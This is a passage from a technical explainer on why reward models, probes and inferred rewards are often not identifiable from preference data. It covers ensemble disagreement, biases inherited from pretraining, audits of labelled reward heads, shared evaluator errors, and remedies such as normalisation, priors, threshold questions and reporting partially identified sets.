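Much of the variance may also come from unfinished training. Fitting a linear head to frozen features is a logistic regression, and with about 50,000 comparisons for 2,048 weights it probably has a single best fit, which all ten heads would eventually reach. But Banerjee and colleagues trained the heads together for only 2,060 steps, at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. With the Adam optimiser, that moves each weight by roughly 0.01, about the size of a typical random starting weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence that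 one short training run gives unreliable scores than that the data leave the scores undetermined. The unreliability still matters because, from 80 runs of training GPT-2 on the average of the ten heads, they estimated a 29% chance of ending up with a worse model than the original, as judged by a larger reward model.

### More recent reward models

The closest recent counterpart to the 25-model experiment varies the whole pretrained model instead of its seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma, to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships,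 such as "friends". Even when two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap shrank early in training and then stabilised without closing. It was smaller for models trained on larger data sets, and they estimate that about 100,000 comparisons are needed to largely remove it. With reward models built on Qwen, a gap remained even at that size. One-word answers are unlike what reward models usually score, so these results don't show how much the choice of base model affects the scores of ordinary responses. But they do show that pretraining can still partly determine a reward model's values after training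 on 77,000 comparisons, a respectable data set.

Benchmarks give limited help in choosing between such models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 100 reward models and found that benchmark scores predicted performance well when developers used the reward model to select responses. For reinforcement learning, the best choice also depended on the language model being trained, and results could be much worse if the reward model came from a different model family than the language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained three small language models and found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse language models. Accuracy on the prompts used for training better predicted the quality of the resulting language models.

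### What the named parts of a reward model measure

Developers can also draw wrong conclusions about what a score means. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, has 19 linear heads with labels such as helpfulness, safety and honesty. A small network sets each head's contribution to the final score based on the prompt. In principle, a developer can then see why a response scored badly.

An independent audit checked whether the heads measure what their labels suggest. Across 1,600 responses from Anthropic's public preference data, the safety head's scores had rank correlations of 0.86 with the honesty head's scores, 0.84 with the harmlessness head's and 0.83 with the truthfulness head's. The heads' weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so, as with probes, very different weights can give similar scores.

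A low safety score might therefore reflect dishonesty, and a low honesty score might reflect unsafe content. But the correlations alone do not show that the heads conflate safety and honesty, because accurate heads would also produce correlated scores if safe responses tend to be honest.

The audit next tested how often each head gave the higher score to the response that people preferred or rated higher:

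| Head | Anthropic's preference data | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ in overall quality | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in the named property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 64% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 64% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

On Anthropic's data, only one of the 19 heads, readability, reached the audit's 65% threshold. HelpSteer2 is a data set with separate human ratings for each property. On its pairs that differ in overall quality, the audit counted every head except readability as valid, even though four of the heads in the table scored below 65% there. The safety head was right 52% of the time on Anthropic's data, 87 to 95% on requests that a model should refuse, and 50% on a set of tricky instructions.

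An analyst who used only one of these data sets could conclude that the heads are meaningless or that they work well, depending on the data set. The first column is a poor test of what a head measures. If people often prefer the shorter answer, a perfect verbosity head will score below 50%. Anthropic's data also mix helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the less harmful answer is often a refusal, which a good helpfulness head should rate low.

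The last column gives the most relevant evidence, and it strongly supports the verbosity head. The complexity result is based on only 35 pairs. The evidence for the helpfulness head is weaker because the safety head scored slightly higher on the same 200 pairs (71% against 67%), although a gap that small could be chance. The developers' names for the heads refer to the data sets that supplied the ratings, and the audit's labels don't all match those names, so the figures for individual heads are less certain than the general pattern.

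### Ambiguity, too little data or a wrong model

When a reward model gives a wrong answer, the data may have been unable to determine the right one, there may have been too few labels, or the model of the labellers may be wrong. The resulting scores can look the same. To tell these causes apart, a developer can refit with increasing amounts of data, check the fit, and try to recover a known reward from labels simulated under the assumed model:

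| Cause | Refits as more labels of the same kind arrive | Fit to the labels | Recovery of a known reward from simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural ambiguity | Keep disagreeing | Good | Fails with any number of labels |
| Too little data | Disagree less and less | Good | Fails now, succeeds with more labels |
| Wrong model | Converge on a wrong answer | Often systematically off | Succeeds |

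In the earlier example, labellers care only about helpfulness, and the developer wants to predict whether they will choose a more helpful answer or a longer one. If the difference in helpfulness always equals the difference in length in the training pairs, refits with different regularisers will give different predictions for this choice, however many labels there are. If the two differences are nearly equal, as in the first plan for that study, the standard error of the predicted reward difference falls from 0.71 with 1,000 comparisons to 0.23 with 10,000 and 0.07 with 100,000.

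Now suppose labellers press the wrong button 10% of the time, and the two responses differ by one unit of helpfulness in half the pairs and by four units in the other half. The true weight on helpfulness is 1, but a Bradley–Terry fit converges to about 0.55, and extra labels only make this wrong estimate more precise. The error shows up as poor calibration, since the fitted model predicts that the better response will win 63% of the one-unit pairs, but the better response actually wins 68%.

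Refitting a model reveals an ambiguity only if the refits vary whatever resolves it, such as the regulariser or the pretrained model. A wrong model can also fit the comparisons perfectly, as in the earlier case of labellers who favour long answers by a fixed amount. Only a measure of quality from outside the comparisons would then expose the error.

McKinney and colleagues generated their labels from a known reward under the Bradley–Terry model, so a wrong model of the labellers can't explain the failures they found. The Llama–Gemma gap shrank with more data, which suggests that too little data was at least part of the cause. Eisenstein and colleagues did not vary the amount of preference data, so their results do not show whether more labels of the same kind would have made the 25 models agree.

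### Why agreement is not evidence of truth

If several reward models agree on a score, it is tempting to trust it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that agreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Write the score from model $j$ as $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is the true quality of the response and $e_j$ is the model's error. For any function $h$ of the response,

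$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h),$$

so the same scores are consistent with a true quality of $q + h$ and errors of $e_j - h$. For example, if five reward models all add two points for a list, their scores are exactly what they would be if lists really made responses two points better.

Disagreement measures only the errors that models do not share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$. With $J$ models,

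$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

One group of models can disagree more than another and still have a more accurate average. Five models with a shared error of standard deviation 1 and independent errors of standard deviation 0.5 typically differ from their average by 0.45, and that average is typically wrong by about 1.02. Five models with no shared error and independent errors of standard deviation 2 typically differ from their average by 1.79, four times as much, but that average is typically wrong by only 0.89.

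A similar problem affects language models that developers use as judges, often to label preference data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten open-weight judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. At that correlation, the average error rate of ten judges has about the same variance as that of 3.5 independent ones. Counting every vote as independent evidence can make a difference between two systems look statistically significant when it isn't. On one category of prompts, this happened in 28% of simulated comparisons.

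Three more capable judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues conclude that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. Wrong reference labels could also explain the correlation, because good judges would all appear to err on the mislabeled pairs. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of pairs, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for numerical scores, noise in the reference can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share.

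Finding a better reference is hard when a prompt has no exact answer. Afrin and Shihab held out two reward models from different families as references. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, whether an ensemble appeared to choose good responses therefore depended on which reference they used.

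## What to do when a parameter is not identifiable

An unidentifiable parameter can be left alone if the ambiguity does not affect the quantity of interest. For example, a developer who only ranks responses to the same prompt can ignore the free constant in the reward. If the ambiguity does matter, the analyst can settle it by convention, simplify the model, add an assumption, collect a different kind of data, or report all the values that remain possible. A convention or a simpler model makes the answer unique but no more accurate.

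### Normalising

Normalising means picking one member of the equivalence class to represent the rest, for instance by requiring all the scores to sum to zero. This loses nothing if every member would give the same answer in the intended use, and it makes separate fits easier to compare. It misleads when someone mistakes a property set by the convention, such as the zero sum, for something learned from the data.

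Wu and colleagues describe a survey in which 52 people made 750 comparisons between 21 online activities. The software set the score of the first activity in the file, "Virtual Meeting", to zero, but only 8 of the comparisons involved it. Eight comparisons carry Fisher information of at most 2, so every other activity's score had a standard error of at least 0.7, and it was hard to say that any activity was more popular than another. When the scores had to sum to zero instead, only "Virtual Meeting" looked very uncertain. Differences between scores are safer to report because they don't depend on how the zero is set.

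When economists infer rewards from behaviour, they often fix the reward of one reference action in each state. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, part of the documentation for a software package, explains why this makes the other rewards unique. For a maximum-entropy agent with a noise level of 1, the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their long-run values. If the reference action $a_0$ has reward $r_0$, the value of each state must satisfy

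$$V(s) = r_0(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a_0\big] - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s).$$

This equation has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, and the remaining rewards follow from it.

The method works well if the analyst knows the reference reward. A wrong guess fits the behaviour equally well, as econirl warns, and can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. In the earlier example of the worthless loop, every true reward was zero. An analyst who assumes that staying in state 1 and waiting in state 2 are both worth zero recovers the true rewards. An analyst who instead assumes that staying in state 1 is worth −1 gets −10 for moving to state 2 and 9 for returning, which is the learned reward that sent the agent round the loop. The error grows from 1 to 10 because an agent that stayed in state 1 forever would receive the mistaken −1 at every step.

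### Reducing the model

Another option is to keep only the combinations of parameters that the data determine. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) suggests rotating the parameters along the eigenvectors of the information matrix to separate these combinations from the undetermined ones. For the probe with two coordinates correlated at 0.98, the analyst would report that the sum of the weights is 1.0 ± 0.2 and their difference is 0 ± 2. This loses no information, but it is useful only if someone wants to know the sum.

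Merging two features is different from dropping one. If helpfulness and length always differ by the same amount in the training pairs, a developer can merge them into a single feature with a weight of 1. Dropping length would fit the data equally well, but the developer would then report a weight of 1 on helpfulness. The model would predict that a more helpful but shorter answer wins 73% of the time, even though the data are just as compatible with 27%.

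A false restriction can improve the answer. Biologists fit probability models to protein sequences and use them to predict how well mutated proteins work, which they call fitness. *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* proves that the sequences alone don't identify fitness, because evolutionary history also shapes them. It finds that current models predict fitness well because they get the distribution of sequences wrong, and that a model that fit the distribution perfectly would predict fitness badly. An analyst needs an outside measurement, such as a laboratory test, to know whether a false restriction is helping.

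### Priors and regularisers

A prior or regulariser makes the estimate unique by assumption. Suppose a probe's two coordinates are always equal and the data fix the sum of the weights at 1. If each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior for the first weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The data have not determined this weight, even though its posterior has shifted and is narrower than the prior. More texts would not narrow it further, and a prior standard deviation of 10 would give a posterior standard deviation of 7.1.

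Statisticians disagree about whether a proper prior (one whose probabilities sum to one) affects identifiability. Some say that with such a prior every parameter is slightly identified and none completely, so analysts should measure how much the prior affects the answer instead of asking whether the parameter is identified. Others treat identifiability as a property of the likelihood, so no prior can change it.

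For claims about what a network represents, the likelihood view is safer. One analyst could centre the priors for the two weights on 1 and 0, and another on 0 and 1, and both would expect exactly the same data. After seeing the data, the first would estimate weights of (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), and no further texts of that kind could show who is right.

An analyst who uses a prior should say where it came from and show how the results change when its centre and width change. Another quick test is to copy every example 100 times and refit the model. If the data determine a quantity, its posterior standard deviation should fall by a factor of about ten. For the first weight in this example, it would stay at 0.71.

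Priors are most useful when they express outside knowledge. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) selects a reward that maximises the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline known or assumed to be much worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. This rules out rewards that give both the same return, although several rewards may still tie for the largest gap. If the baseline is better in some respect, the method may select a reward that penalises that strength.

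### Two extra questions about each response

New kinds of data can shrink the equivalence class. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the rewards compatible with several sources of feedback are those compatible with every source. A new source therefore helps if it rules out rewards that the existing sources allow. Choosing more informative comparisons cannot separate rewards that no comparison can distinguish.

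Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, apply this idea to disagreement between people. Some responses strike everyone as mediocre, while others delight half the readers and annoy the rest. To represent the difference, a Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a spread $s$, and assumes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

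where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number changes nothing either. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, both the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt.

Fang and colleagues add two questions about individual responses: is this response above a low threshold $\tau_1$, and is it above a high threshold $\tau_2$? The chance of a yes is $q_k = \Phi\big((r - \tau_k)/s\big)$. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

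$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, the questions separate two explanations that comparisons cannot:

| Mean and spread of A | Mean and spread of B | A preferred to B | A above −1 | A above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 76% | 98% | 50% |
| 2 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 76% | 93% | 69% |

One threshold would not be enough, because multiplying every mean's distance from it and every spread by the same factor would leave every answer unchanged. The values −1 and 1 are only a normalisation. The new information comes from the answers, and it depends on people applying the same two standards to every prompt. The thresholds should be neither so close together that the two questions are nearly redundant nor so extreme that almost everyone gives the same answer.

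Fang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known means and spreads, using 10,000 training examples and 20 random seeds. The model trained on both questions recovered these parameters better than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone, and remained clearly better even when 40% of the threshold labels were corrupted. Because the simulated labellers followed the assumed model exactly, the test confirms that the method can recover the parameters, but not that real people answer this way.

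The results with language models are harder to interpret. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and one preference data set, accuracy on a benchmark rose from 73% for the Gaussian model to between 78% and 82% with threshold labels. But those labels came from an existing reward model or from language-model judges, which scored 82 to 93% on the benchmark by themselves, so the new model may simply have learned from better judges. Resolving the ambiguity cannot explain the gain by itself, because accuracy on pairs depends only on the preference probabilities, which are the same throughout the equivalence class. Each judge also rated each response only once, so its labels contain no direct information about how much people disagree. To learn that, developers would have to ask people the two questions.

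### New data for probes

For probes, the most direct remedy is to label texts in which the correlated properties do not always occur together. In the earlier example, truth and a confident tone always coincided, and the fitted weights were (2, 2). If true and false statements are equally likely to sound confident, logistic regression converges to (2, 0), which puts no weight on tone. This remedy works only for properties that the analyst thinks of and can vary separately.

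Data from varied sources can help even without tone labels. Suppose tone matches truth in 90% of news articles but only 60% of forum posts. The weights (2, 0) give calibrated probabilities in both sources, while a probe that also uses tone can be calibrated in at most one. An analyst can therefore look for a probe that is calibrated in every source. This assumes that the relation between truth and the activations is the same in every source, but that the relation between truth and tone varies. If tone matched truth equally often in both sources, the second source would not help distinguish the probes.

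Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried their original and perturbed steering vectors on new topics and genres. The two kinds of vector still had fairly similar effects, but the new prompts gave no particular reason to expect a difference. They suggest that requiring independence, sparsity or invariance across environments might single out one vector, but they did not test this.

Intervening on a network's activations can show whether the network uses a direction, which labels cannot show, but it may not identify a single vector. The result is informative only if the altered activations are close to ones the network normally produces and the output measure responds to the probed property rather than to general disruption.

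### Keeping the ambiguity

When none of these remedies is available, the analyst can report every value that fits the data. Economists call this set identification or partial identification. The economist Charles Manski developed much of it for questions such as the effect of a policy. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* explains that for such questions it is natural to bound the original quantity instead of replacing it with one that the data determine.

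Suppose a developer asks 500 people whether they prefer response A to response B. A hundred skip the question, and 70% of the rest choose A. Depending on what the others think, between 56% and 76% of the whole group prefers A, or between about 52% and 80% after allowing for sampling error. The developer can conclude that a majority prefers A without assuming that people who skipped the question resemble those who answered. Asking more people would reduce the sampling error, but the 20-point gap between 56% and 76% would remain if a fifth of them kept skipping.

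The same approach works for the reward model that could not separate helpfulness from length. Its weights must sum to 1. If the developer is also willing to assume that labellers dislike neither helpfulness nor length, each weight lies between 0 and 1:

| Difference in helpfulness and length | Possible reward difference | Chance that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 73% |
| (2, 1) | 1 to 2 | 73% to 88% |
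| (1, −1) | −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% |

The developer can say that people will prefer the first response in a (2, 1) pair, because every reward function that fits the data scores it higher. For a (1, −1) pair, the data don't determine which response people will prefer. With noisy data, the developer can profile the reward difference to find the range of values that fit. An ensemble samples only some of the weights that fit, so its range may be too narrow.

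*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) takes this approach to players' behaviour. If the observed play does not satisfy a rank condition, its method constructs the set of feasible rewards instead of a single estimate.

Sometimes a user needs a single number. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the one with the smallest worst-case error, which is the midpoint of the range when the goal is to estimate how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with her preference for always steering right over always steering left having any strength between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, is off by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be off by 1.64. The true strength was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the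 feedback did not even determine which policy Alice preferred, so anyone who reports the midpoint should also report the range. The range also depends on their assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a higher limit could widen the range but not narrow it.

A cautious agent might maximise its worst-case reward, but its choice can then depend on how the rewards are normalised. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a choice between two actions that lead to the same state, where each reward could be anything from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so an analyst might set the second reward to zero or make the two average zero. If the second reward is set to zero, the agent always chooses the second action, because the first could be worth −1. If the two average zero, it chooses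 each action with equal probability. With the original rewards, every choice has the same worst case.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by normalising through potential shaping, with a potential of zero in the starting state. They prove that this doesn't affect the worst case. Another solution is to minimise the worst-case regret, the loss compared with the best action under the same reward. Added constants then cancel. In this example, tossing a coin has a worst-case regret of 0.5, compared with 1 for always choosing the same action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives another example in which the best cautious policy randomises evenly.

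Optimizing for the worst case among the compatible reward functions lowers performance whenever the worst case isn't the true one, and it is useless if the set of compatible functions is unbounded. It makes most sense when mistakes have serious consequences. A developer may also be able to avoid the choice, for example by asking a person whenever the compatible reward functions rank the responses differently.

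The following table matches common diagnoses to their remedies, and to tempting responses that would only hide the problem:

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What would only hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt has its own free constant | Compare scores only within prompts, or ask threshold questions | Setting each prompt's average score to zero and then comparing prompts |
| Nobody compared responses across two groups | Label pairs that link the groups | Penalising large scores |
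| Two features always differ together | Label pairs that separate them, or merge them | Dropping one feature |
| Comparisons leave the mean and spread of rewards open | Ask people two threshold questions about each response | Giving every response the same spread |
| Behaviour leaves potential shaping open | Observe the agent in a sufficiently different environment, or use a reference reward known from other evidence | Guessing the reference reward |
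| The annotators' reliability could have the opposite sign | Find one annotator known to be reliable | Starting training with equal trust in everyone |
| A probe has fewer examples than dimensions | Label more texts, or report only stable predictions | Refitting a penalised probe with new seeds |
| The labelled examples are separable | Report one-sided limits on the weights | Stopping training early and quoting a standard error |
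| Two properties always coincide in the texts | Add texts in which they come apart | Adding more texts of the same kind |
| It is unclear whether the network uses a direction | Intervene, with random directions as controls | Improving the probe's accuracy |
| Several reward models may share an error | Measure quality in some other way | Adding similar models to the ensemble |
| No new data are available | Report the compatible set and act only on what holds across it | Reporting one member of the set as the estimate |
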